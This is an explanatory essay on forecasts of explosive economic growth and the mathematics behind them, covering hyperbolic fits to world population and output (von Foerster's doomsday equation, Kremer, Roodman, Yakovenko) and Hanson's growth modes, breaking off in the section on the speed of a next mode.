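# Forecasts of explosive technological growth, and how to measure technological progress in years

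## What explosive growth means and how growth is measured

Explosive growth is growth about ten times faster than today's. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year since 1900, so for the economy as a whole the term means growth of more than 30% a year. Most forecasters who take this prospect seriously think artificial intelligence would be the cause, because machines that could do people's work, including research, would remove the limit that the number of human workers now sets on growth. Some also point out that growth has sped up a great deal over the very long run of history.

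The idea is older than the term. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memoir of his late friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrases the conversation in one sentence and gives no date or mechanism.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* did much to popularise the word "singularity", quoted both Good and von Neumann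 but distinguished their ideas. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

The 30% threshold has a more recent and more practical origin. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined "transformative" AI as AI that drives world output to grow by about 20–30% a year. Her colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether economics gave grounds for ruling out such growth, and set his threshold at 30%. That figure is a convention, since nothing in growth theory changes at 30% and growth of 25% a year would be nearly as strange.

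*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which output in a given year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If an economy collapses from 100 to 50 and climbs back to 75 in a year, it has grown by 50% but still produces less than it did before the collapse.

Doubling times make these rates easier to picture. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is about 23 years at 3% growth (0.693/0.0296) and about 2.6 years at 30% (0.693/0.262).

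*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a plain-language companion piece, uses historical examples to illustrate a tenfold speedup. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between about 1880 and 1950; at the faster pace, this would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, cost about $10,000 and allowed half an hour of talk. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken four years at the faster pace. Davidson allows that some fields, such as fundamental physics, might not speed up at all, provided that others make up the difference.

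He also says that ten years of explosive growth would bring as much progress as the last hundred years, which slightly overstates it. Ten years of growth at 30% a year multiplies output by 13.8, while a century at 3% multiplies it by 19.2, so the decade would bring as much growth as about 89 years at 3%.

### Output, technology and AI capability

Forecasts of an acceleration concern at least three different quantities, and people often slide from one to another.

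Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is the global version of gross domestic product (GDP). It also equals world population times average income, because the money buyers spend becomes somebody's income. GWP can therefore double because there are twice as many people or because people are twice as rich. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) points out that until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, and growth in GWP was mostly growth in population. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Population growth and poorer countries catching up account for the rest of GWP's 3% annual growth.

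GWP leaves out free goods and services, such as web searches. So far the omission looks small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014, compared with average growth of 2.5%.

In growth theory, technology means knowledge. Roodman's example is the know-how for making a smartphone, as opposed to the phone itself. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a drill or a field, so a single discovery can raise productivity everywhere.

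Economists can't measure knowledge directly, so they infer it from total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They take the growth of output, subtract what extra workers and machines account for, and treat the remainder as growth in TFP. Suppose output grows by 3%, labour by 1% and capital by 3%, with weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital. The inputs account for 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 percentage points, which leaves 1.4 for TFP. The remainder also includes other things that raise output from the same inputs, such as better management, and it excludes discoveries that nobody has put to use yet.

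AI capability has no natural unit. Researchers track it with test scores or with effective compute, which is the computing power used to build a system multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms.

Any one of these quantities can accelerate without the others. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which technology does not advance and the only change is that money can buy AI workers. If an AI that does one person's work costs about $15,000 and the economy saves a fifth of its output, GWP grows by about 30% a year.

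They also consider the opposite case, in which strong preferences for human work hold GWP down while energy use or chip production explodes. People might insist on human therapists and teachers, and chess fans already pay to watch human players whom any good program could beat. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such preferences are strong enough to have this effect. AI capability can also improve before output or TFP rises, because a system that passes a harder test adds nothing to either until people have reorganised some work around it.

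### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth a quantity X grows at a fixed rate g:

dX/dt = g·X

The doubling time never changes. Under hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with the size of X:

dX/dt = a·X^(1+b), with b > 0

Dividing by X gives a growth rate of a·X^b. The exponent b measures how strongly the size of X affects its growth rate, and growth is exponential when b is zero.

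The hyperbolic equation has a peculiar consequence. Divide both sides by X^(1+b) and integrate from the starting value X₀, and the result is

X^(−b) = X₀^(−b) − a·b·t

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·b·X₀^b). Since X carries a negative exponent on the left, X must become infinite at that moment. The starting growth rate g₀ equals a·X₀^b, so the waiting time simplifies to

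t* = 1/(b·g₀)

This is the singularity date, counted in years from the start. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates b at about 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE. Put that together with growth of 3% a year and the wait is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Halving either number doubles the wait. (A curve fitted to the whole of history can give quite another date, because the growth rate along the curve need not match the rate of the moment.)

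The two kinds of growth look alike for some time. In the table, both start at 1 and initially grow 3% a year, with b set at 0.5, which puts the singularity date at year 66.7. The growth rates are instantaneous.

| Year | Exponential: level | Hyperbolic: level | Hyperbolic: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.3% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 7.5% |
| 60 | 6.0 | 100 | 30% |
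| 66 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 300% |

The first doubling on the hyperbolic path takes 19.5 years, the next 13.8 and the one after 9.8. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 66.7 years. Some curves, such as the double exponential, also grow faster than exponentially but have no singularity date, because they never reach infinity in a finite time.

Roodman uses a toy example to show why an economy might follow such a path. It has four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. Each starts at 1 unit, and output starts at 1. Over one generation people reinvest enough to double every input. Doubling the first three duplicates the economy, and doubling technology makes the duplicated economy twice as productive, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains 4 units and goes from 2 to 6, and output rises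 ninefold, to 36. If technology had stood still, or had grown at a rate fixed from outside the economy, this self-reinforcing acceleration would not have started.

Infinite output is impossible, and modellers do not forecast it. Roodman follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who take a singularity as a sign that someone has applied a model outside the conditions it suits, where some neglected factor starts to matter. He suggests three possible factors. First, real innovations take time to adopt, whereas calculus represents innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world at once. Second, the equations fix the share of output that people reinvest, though people living through such a change would surely alter their behaviour. Third, only limited energy reaches the economy from the sun and the earth's interior.

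When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity depletes, his simulated economy took off, exhausted them and collapsed. So a model can accelerate as history did without running to infinity. The last stretch of the curve is impossible, but that does not by itself discredit the earlier part, where explosive growth occurs. On a hyperbola, the growth rate has risen tenfold once nine-tenths of the time to infinity has passed, which is why the path in the table reaches 30% at year 60. Whether the equation still holds at year 60 is an empirical question.

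### The idea production function

The toy example leaves open how research effort becomes technology. Growth economists describe this with an idea production function:

dA/dt = δ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount of new technology that arrives per unit of time. A is the existing level of technology, usually measured by TFP. E is research effort, such as the number of people doing research. The constant δ sets the general productivity of research.

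The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would produce twice as many new ideas. In practice some researchers work on the same discovery, so λ is normally below 1. If λ is 0.75, for example, doubling the number of researchers produces 68% more new ideas.

The exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·E^λ·A^(−β), and when β is positive this rate falls as A rises unless effort increases. In Davidson's formulation, each successive 1% increase in the level of technology takes more research effort than the last. Old knowledge can still help new research. When β is between 0 and 1, a higher A increases the absolute amount that a given effort discovers, but less than proportionally.

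The returns to research, r, is the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. For technology to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to grow 1/r times as fast as technology does. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of r of about 0.32 for American TFP from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, 1% annual growth in TFP requires research effort to grow by about 3% a year. By the time TFP has doubled, sustaining the same growth rate takes nearly nine times the original research effort.

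Growth therefore depends on how E changes. If effort is fixed and β is positive, growth fades, but if effort grows at a constant rate, technology settles into exponential growth. This is the usual explanation of the past century, in which a growing number of researchers has produced only a steady rise in incomes.

The remaining possibility is that technology raises E. For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson notes that this loop from output to population can make growth faster than exponential even when ideas get harder to find. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier.

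AI could restore the feedback loop. Suppose that AI does all the research and that its labour grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with a multiple of A turns the idea production function into the hyperbolic equation, with b = λ − β, so progress accelerates when λ exceeds β (r above 1). An estimate of 0.32 is well below that threshold. Growth in the whole economy could still accelerate, however, because output can also buy more machines and AI workers, and this second loop lowers the returns to research needed for acceleration.

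### Counting progress in years

Advances in medicine, chips and farming are measured in different units, so time is the only common scale forecasters have for describing how much an acceleration would change. "Ten years of progress in one" is also meaningful to people who have never heard of TFP. But the phrase is definite only once the forecaster has chosen a measure, such as GWP or TFP, and a reference rate, which is the past rate of progress by which to divide the advance. A 30% rise in GWP is about 9 years of progress at the modern rate of 3% a year. At 0.3% a year, a rate that GWP growth first exceeded around 1400 in the data Davidson uses, the same rise is 88 years of progress. The choice of measure can matter even more. If GWP rose 30% in one year entirely because of added AI workers, with TFP unchanged, that would be about nine years of progress in output at the modern rate, but no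 progress in technology.

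## Dates obtained by fitting a hyperbola to world population and output

If past growth has followed a hyperbola, a forecaster with a long enough data series can estimate the curve's singularity date, the future year in which it becomes infinite. For example, the forecaster can take two thousand years of world population estimates, assume that the growth rate has risen with the size of the population, and find the hyperbola that passes closest to the points.

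With calendar dates in place of years from the start, the solution of the hyperbolic equation is

X = K/(D − t)^k

Here t is the date, D is the singularity date and K is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent k is 1/b, so k is smaller when size affects growth more strongly. Taking logarithms turns the equation into ln X = ln K − k·ln(D − t). The points on a graph of ln X against ln(D − t) form a straight line only if D is right, so a researcher can try different dates and keep the one that gives the straightest line.

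When k is 1, 1/X falls along a straight line and reaches zero at D, so D can be found by extending the line with a ruler. World population was about 0.61 billion in 1700 and 3.0 billion in 1960. Its inverse fell from 1.64 to 0.33 over those 260 years, or by 0.0050 a year. At that rate, it would reach zero after another 66 years, in 2026.

Ancient figures have little influence on the date. Moving D from 2026 to 2036 lengthens the interval between 1 CE and the singularity by half a percent, a difference too small to test with any estimate of the Roman-era population. The same change lengthens the interval from 1960 by 15%. Data from the last few centuries therefore determine when the curve becomes infinite, though the early points help to show that growth accelerated.

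### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) put the singularity date of world population at Friday 13 November 2026. They found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 in the literature, and left out of the fit any that seemed to copy another.

Population models of the time usually assumed that growth slows as numbers rise, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, because crowded animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and so form coalitions. In game theory terms, a large enough coalition turns humanity into a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger population would then be better at surviving, so its growth rate should rise with its size. They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the number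 of people, and estimated k from the data.

A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The paper attaches an error of 5.5 years to the date, 0.14 × 10^11 to the constant and 0.009 to the exponent. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates in the fit was 7%. Since k is so close to 1, the growth rate along this curve is almost exactly proportional to population (b is 1.01), and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. (The paper prints a coefficient of 0.445 for the doubling time, but its own equation gives 0.50.)

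The 0.87 at the end of the date is the fraction of the year that has passed by mid-November. The date has an error of several years either way, so naming the day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The authors made the joke because they wanted population to stop growing as it had for two millennia, which is the condition the paper's subtitle attaches to the date. They thought technology would go on feeding everyone, as it always had, so their great-great-grandchildren would die of crowding rather than hunger. They proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would roughly halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to a little over two children.

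They also calculated that Charlemagne, given the equation and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This test favours the equation, because Charlemagne would have had no reason to choose it, and the researchers chose it after seeing the data up to 1958. Extended backwards, the curve gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, which they noted was longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. For 1 CE it gives 95 million people, while the historical estimates that later researchers mostly prefer are about 170 million.

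### How population left the curve

The table compares the population given by the equation with the United Nations' estimates, in billions. The growth rates are annual averages since the previous row, calculated before rounding.

| Year | Equation | Actual | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.05 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
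| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 10.6% | 1.1% |

The equation seemed accurate for a generation. The mathematician James Serrin (1975), in *Is "Doomsday" on Target?*, and the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby (1987), in *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, both published in *Science*, compared it with newer figures and found that world population was larger than it predicted.

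The last two columns show why those checks were less reassuring than they seemed. By 1987 population had been growing more slowly than the curve for about a decade. It was still above the curve only because of an earlier lead, which lasted until the mid-1990s. Comparing levels can therefore seem to confirm a hyperbola for twenty years after growth has stopped following it. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the change sooner.

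After 2000 the gap between the equation and the actual population became very large. The equation gives 96 billion people for the start of 2025 and 179 billion one year before doomsday. Moving doomsday later by the stated error of 5.5 years still gives about 25 billion for 2025, three times the real number.

The pencil-and-ruler method gives a later date when applied to more recent populations. A line through the inverse populations of 1960 and 2000 reaches zero in 2038, while a line through those of 2000 and 2025 reaches zero in about 2101. The date has moved 63 years later in 25 years. If population were growing exponentially, it would have moved only 25 years later. Population growth is therefore now slower than exponential, and the growth rate falls as the population gets larger.

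Demographers explain this by the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and population surges while birth rates remain high. That surge carried world population above the curve in the mid-twentieth century. Birth rates fall later. The average woman had 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the UN figures that Roodman cites. By 2025 she had 2.2, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), compared with the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable in the long run. Population is still rising, but its growth has been slowing for decades, according to UN figures reported in Buchholz's *Global population growth is slowing* (2026).

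Von Foerster and colleagues had prescribed a family of a little over two children. Some governments pressed for this, China's most of all, but nobody built a worldwide peoplo-stat. The economist Oded Galor, whose account Roodman follows, attributes most of the decline in fertility to better technology, which raised the demand for educated workers and led parents to have fewer children and invest more in each.

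### The loop from people to ideas and back

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave a more precise reason for expecting a hyperbola than talk of coalitions against nature. He described a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Deriving a hyperbola from this loop takes only a few lines.

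Start with food. Output Y depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land. If m is the weight of land in production, then

Y = A·P^(1−m)

and income per person is A·P^(−m), which falls as people crowd onto the land. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income rises above a subsistence level s, until crowding has pushed income back down to it. Setting A·P^(−m) equal to s gives

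P = (A/s)^(1/m)

Technology thus determines how many people are alive. If m is one third, doubling the level of technology, A, supports eight times as many people at the same standard of living. The growth rate of population is 1/m times that of technology.

Now add ideas. In the simplest version every person has the same small chance of inventing something that everybody can use, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, δ·P. Population then grows at the rate (δ/m)·P, which means

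dP/dt = (δ/m)·P²

This is the hyperbolic equation with b equal to 1, close to the 1.01 that von Foerster and colleagues had found without using economics.

Growth can accelerate through this loop even when ideas are quite hard to find. If population replaces research effort in the idea production function and the link between P and A is kept, the exponent becomes b = λ − β·m. Growth then accelerates as long as r, the returns to research, exceeds m, land's weight. With m at a third, r has to be above 0.33, whereas it would have to be above 1 if the number of researchers only kept pace with A. The threshold is lower because a small advance in farming adds a disproportionate number of people who can think about the next one. The modern American estimate of r is 0.32, almost exactly at the threshold, but that economy is so unlike an ancient one that the comparison is suggestive at best.

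Kremer first tested the loop by assembling a population series going back a million years, and found that growth had been faster when there were more people. On data up to 1960 he estimated b at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, and another specification gave 1.03. Roodman objects that Kremer treated the random error in each observed growth rate as independent. In a self-reinforcing process a shock alters everything after it, so an early plague should delay all later growth. Roodman's own method, on similar data, gives a b of roughly half Kremer's 1.03. That is still well above zero, so it still implies accelerating growth, but the exponent is much less certain than either man's standard error suggests.

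The other test compared human populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. They lived on land masses of very different sizes: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If people are the source of ideas, the larger places should have advanced faster. By 1500 their technology did rank in order of size. The Old World had ocean-going ships and guns, the Americas had cities and farming, and Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians also hunted and gathered, but with simpler tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

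Five places would line up this way by chance only 1 time in 120. But larger regions also had other advantages, such as more species to domesticate, and the effects of size depend on how easily ideas can travel. Roodman cites the geographer Jared Diamond's argument that Africa's north–south axis created ecological barriers to the spread of innovations. The regions' growth histories can't provide further tests. Roodman considered fitting them separately but gave up, because the record for the Americas before contact with Europe is too short and uncertain, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that fitting it alone changes little.

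Falling birth rates break the loop at the step where more food leads to more people. Once richer parents choose to have fewer children, population (P) no longer follows technology (A). If population grows at some steady rate n for other reasons, technology growth settles at r·n a year. The same change allowed incomes to rise, because extra people no longer absorbed every gain in output, so the end of the population hyperbola benefited those living through it.

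Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) brought this argument to a wide readership. He argues that economic growth was also heading for a singularity until around 1960, when humanity could no longer turn wealth into researchers by feeding more children. He adds that AI could provide a new way to do so, which economic models of automation describe in detail.

Whether a model of the feedback between population and technology produces a singularity date can depend on a choice of functional form that few readers would notice. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee modelled population and technology with much the same causes as Kremer later used, and he included a slowing of population growth as technology advances. But Roodman points out that Lee wrote his equations in logarithms, and that their solutions are double exponentials, which have no singularity date.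 Kremer reworked the model with standard production functions, and his version does have a singularity.

### Roodman's random model of output

Output might keep accelerating after population stops doing so, because incomes can also rise. Roodman therefore fitted his curve to gross world product (GWP), which he calculated by multiplying estimates of world population by estimates of income per person, taken mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison. He assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and filled most of the gaps before 1500 by interpolation, so the ancient figures are partly guesses.

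He wanted to set an "outside view" against the usual forecast. The usual forecast is an inside view, based on the particulars of the case. It holds that world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing, the richest economies have grown steadily for two centuries, and countries that catch up with them tend to slow down. An outside view is based only on how growth has changed in the past.

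The earlier fits treated history as a smooth curve with some measurement error around it. Roodman builds chance into the process itself:

dY = (a·Y^(1+b) − c·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+b))·dW

Y is GWP. The first term in the brackets is the familiar hyperbolic growth, and c is a rate of decay, for capital wearing out and knowledge getting lost. The last term, which is new, adds a random shock dW at each instant, with σ setting the size of the shocks. With these shocks, a good or bad century changes the starting point for the next, so the wheel might be invented a thousand years early in one run of the equation and never in another.

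This gives a range of dates instead of a single one and allows for histories in which the explosion never comes. It also handles unevenly spaced data. Observations in Roodman's series are thousands of years apart at the start and ten years apart at the end. Because the equation describes change at every instant, it implies how much random variation should accumulate over a gap of any length.

The shock term has its odd form for convenience. Substituting X = Y^(−b), the same step that gave the singularity date in the deterministic case, turns the equation into one that financial economists already use to model interest rates. Without shocks, X falls steadily to zero, at which point Y becomes infinite. Shocks make X fluctuate, and Y becomes infinite only if X reaches zero. A known formula gives the probability of every later value. But this form requires the shocks to grow in proportion to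 Y^(1+b/2), so a larger economy suffers larger shocks relative to its size, whether or not the historical data show this pattern. Roodman says that this rigidity may lead the model to misjudge how much randomness there has been.

To fit the equation, he calculates how probable each observation was, given the one before it. He then looks for the values of a, b, c and σ that make the whole sequence as probable as possible. The oldest observations get about a third of the weight of modern ones. When he tested the method on simulated histories with a known b, its estimates of b had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

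In Roodman's preferred version, the series starts in 10,000 BCE and has one observation per decade after 1950. The estimate of b is 0.55, and the median explosion year, starting from the GWP of 2019, is 2047. The standard error of that median is 8 years. Under the fitted model, the probability that random variation prevents the explosion forever is about 10^−69. This figure assumes that the equation is exactly right and will remain so, which Roodman himself does not believe.

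Choices about the data matter more than the standard error implies. If the series starts a million years ago and uses annual figures after 1950, the median is 2060. With one figure per decade instead, it is 2041. Roodman distrusts the annual data because booms and recessions cancel out within a few years, which makes the model underestimate growth at high levels of GWP. He also prefers to start after the birth of language, because he thinks technology began to work differently once people could share ideas in words. Both reasons are sensible, and he describes his preference as mild. He also tested how errors in the ancient figures would affect the date. Reducing the earliest figures by nearly two-thirds, and later ones by progressively less, moved it only to 2050, and raising them in the same pattern gave 2043.

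Starting from the gross world product of a million years ago, the million-year version of Roodman's model gives a 98% chance that humanity never takes off. Roodman suggests that takeoff may really have been a fluke, which we observe because only a species that had taken off could study the question. The other explanation is that the model leaves out too much, which he thinks is surely the case. With a start in 10,000 BCE instead, the chance of never taking off falls to one in six billion.

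### Where the fit fails

The preferred model fits the overall history of GWP well. Roodman ran thousands of simulated histories forward from 10,000 BCE, and actual GWP stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. As a stricter check, he calculated each observation's percentile in the distribution the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model is right, those percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one to the next.

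The percentiles rise from 1820 to 1870 to 1913 because growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted. From 1960 onwards they fall at every date because growth has not sped up as the model predicts. When Roodman refitted the model for each date using only earlier data, as a forecaster of the time would have had to, the model's errors in both periods became more pronounced.

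The second failure matters most for the date. On a hyperbola with b of 0.55, a singularity 28 years away implies a current growth rate of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. The world economy was growing at 3% in 2019, about half that rate, so the curve that explodes in 2047 already doesn't match the economy at the start of the forecast. With 3% growth and the same b, the singularity is 61 years away.

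Another of Roodman's checks points the same way, although he does not draw attention to it. To compare his data with an older GWP series by the economist Bradford De Long, he cut his own off at 2000. The median explosion year was then 2031 on his data and 2022 on De Long's. Extending Roodman's data to 2019 moved his median to 2047, so the forecast explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. The date forecast from population also receded, but faster, after population stopped following its hyperbola.

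When Roodman fits the model to population alone, the median explosion date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. He presumes that the fall in fertility explains the delay. The model fits income per person badly, because income hardly changed for millennia and then rose sharply. It can match that suddenness only with feedback so strong (b is 1.7) that its typical history explodes by 6600 BCE. It has the same problem with output per person in France, which Roodman uses to represent the technological frontier. To stay nearly flat for ten thousand years and then rise suddenly, a self-reinforcing quantity must interact with at least one other, as population and technology do in Kremer's model.

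Roodman's conclusion is milder than the date 2047 suggests. He does not think the outside view should simply overrule the inside one. He says acceleration is easy to explain, and illustrates this with a toy economy that has four inputs. Steady growth is harder to explain, and economists usually get it by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate. Population is the natural candidate, but its growth rate in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept rising at its usual pace. Without a good theory of that steadiness, he finds it hard to rule out that the past two centuries are a pause in the acceleration, or a transition to slower growth. The system may also be unstable in the other direction, towards collapse. He concludes that the naive inside view underestimates how far growth could depart from its recent path.

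This reading is reasonable given the model's poor recent record. The long acceleration is evidence that growth rates are not fixed, so a forecast of 2.5% growth for the rest of the century should have wider error bars than it usually gets. The 2047 date has much weaker support because it depends on a feedback that appears weaker in the data since 1960 than in earlier data.

### A peak in place of a singularity

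Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, re-examined population using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that a single hyperbola never described all of it. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE growth was close to exponential, and population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. Growth then accelerated gently. Around 1700 the pace jumped about fourfold, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Only after that does he see the fast hyperbola of the doomsday equation, with k equal to 1 and a singularity date of 2030. Von Foerster and colleagues were nearly right about the date but wrong to assume that their law covered two thousand years.

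Several dates fit the data up to 2000 almost equally well, because a larger exponent k can compensate for a later date. Johansen and Sornette used those data in 2001 to try dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and obtained k values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Yakovenko chooses 2030 because the inverse population departed from its straight line after 2000 instead of continuing towards zero.

To describe the bend, he borrows a formula from quantum physics, where two energy levels that seem about to cross veer away from each other:

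N = C/√((2030 − t)² + τ²)

C is 263 billion person-years and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, the second term under the root is negligible, and the formula is nearly an ordinary hyperbola. Close to 2030, that term dominates and keeps the root above zero, so population reaches a maximum of C/τ, or 8.23 billion, in 2030 and then declines. Yakovenko notes that the shortest growth time this allows, 64 years, is about a human lifespan, and suggests that population growth could not have sped up beyond that limit.

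The physicist Sergei Kapitza had proposed another way to round off the hyperbola, in which population grows fastest at the singularity date and then levels off. Yakovenko rejects this curve because the yearly increase in population had already peaked by about 2000, decades too early for a singularity date of 2030. That argument counts against Kapitza's curve but does not establish Yakovenko's. The data up to 2023 cover the approach to the population peak in Yakovenko's curve, but not the decline after it.

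The formula's weak part is the decline it predicts after 2030. Because it squares the distance from 2030, the curve is symmetric about that year, and population in 2062 is the same as in 1998, at 5.82 billion. Short of a catastrophe, population cannot fall by the required 2.4 billion in 32 years. About 62 million people now die each year. If ageing raises the average to 80 million, deaths over the period will total about 2.6 billion. The predicted fall would then allow only about 150 million births in all, not much more than the number of babies now born in a single year.

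Yakovenko's forecast for 2030 already looks doubtful. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, a German news report from July 2026, gives the UN's estimate of current population as 8.3 billion, which is above his maximum. He fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, so the overshoot alone is weak evidence against the forecast. The growth rate is stronger evidence, because his formula implies growth of about 0.4% in 2026 and the actual rate is about twice that.

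In *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024), the United Nations expects a much later peak, of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Yakovenko's formula gives around 3.5 billion for 2100. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Demographers calculate these projections country by country from births, deaths and ages. Population keeps rising for decades after fertility has dropped to replacement level because women born when families were larger are still having children.

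Yakovenko observes that the UN has been moving its projected population peak closer to the present, and he expects this to continue. Recent data support him. China's population is already 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection, according to Wood Mackenzie, and the UN's low-birth-rate scenario peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick project a peak of about 9 billion by 2056 if present trends continue, as the Russian outlet APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* reports. They think world fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026, the year of von Foerster's doomsday.

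Yakovenko says the population peak may come a decade or two later than he predicts, a delay he calls minuscule on the scale of human history. Even in the low-birth-rate scenario, the peak comes slightly more than two decades after his date, and the population in 2100 is still 7 billion, twice what his curve predicts.

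## Dates obtained from the spacing of past transitions

Roodman's model treats twelve thousand years of output as one continuous curve. Many historians instead divide the same period into stages of hunting and gathering, farming, and industry, with fairly steady growth within each stage. A forecaster who accepts this division can measure the time between past transitions and how much each one sped up economic growth, then assume that the next transition will resemble them.

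### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson put this idea into equations in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). According to Roodman, he was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long span. The May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates of world output between two million BCE and 2000 CE, most of them from De Long's series. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson had only two population estimates, of about ten thousand people in two million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

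In this model, a growth mode is a way of producing things that expands at its own constant rate. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy but grows over a hundred times faster than the old one. It eventually becomes the larger part, and the whole economy then grows at the new rate. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may only become possible once the economy has reached a certain size, density or level of technology.

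The simplest version adds the modes together. In the version Hanson prefers, the output x of the old mode and the output y of the new one combine as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. When a is 1, the total is the plain sum of the outputs. When a is large, the total is close to the larger output, so the economy switches abruptly. When a is close to zero, the economy switches slowly. Hanson's fit gave an a of 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which complemented farming.

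| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | over 9.2 by 2000 | 140 times |

The top row shows the growth of the largest animal brains, which is not economic growth and is included only for comparison. In the other rows, doublings measure output relative to what the earlier modes would have produced alone, so industry could achieve more than nine doublings before becoming dominant.

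The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, and it was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His model accounts for the difference by placing the present in the middle of a long transition. He looked for something that had been growing at the new pace all along, and found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that the new mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

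### The speed and date of a next mode

To estimate the speed of a next mode, Hanson divides 6.3 years by each of the past speedups. The results are 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

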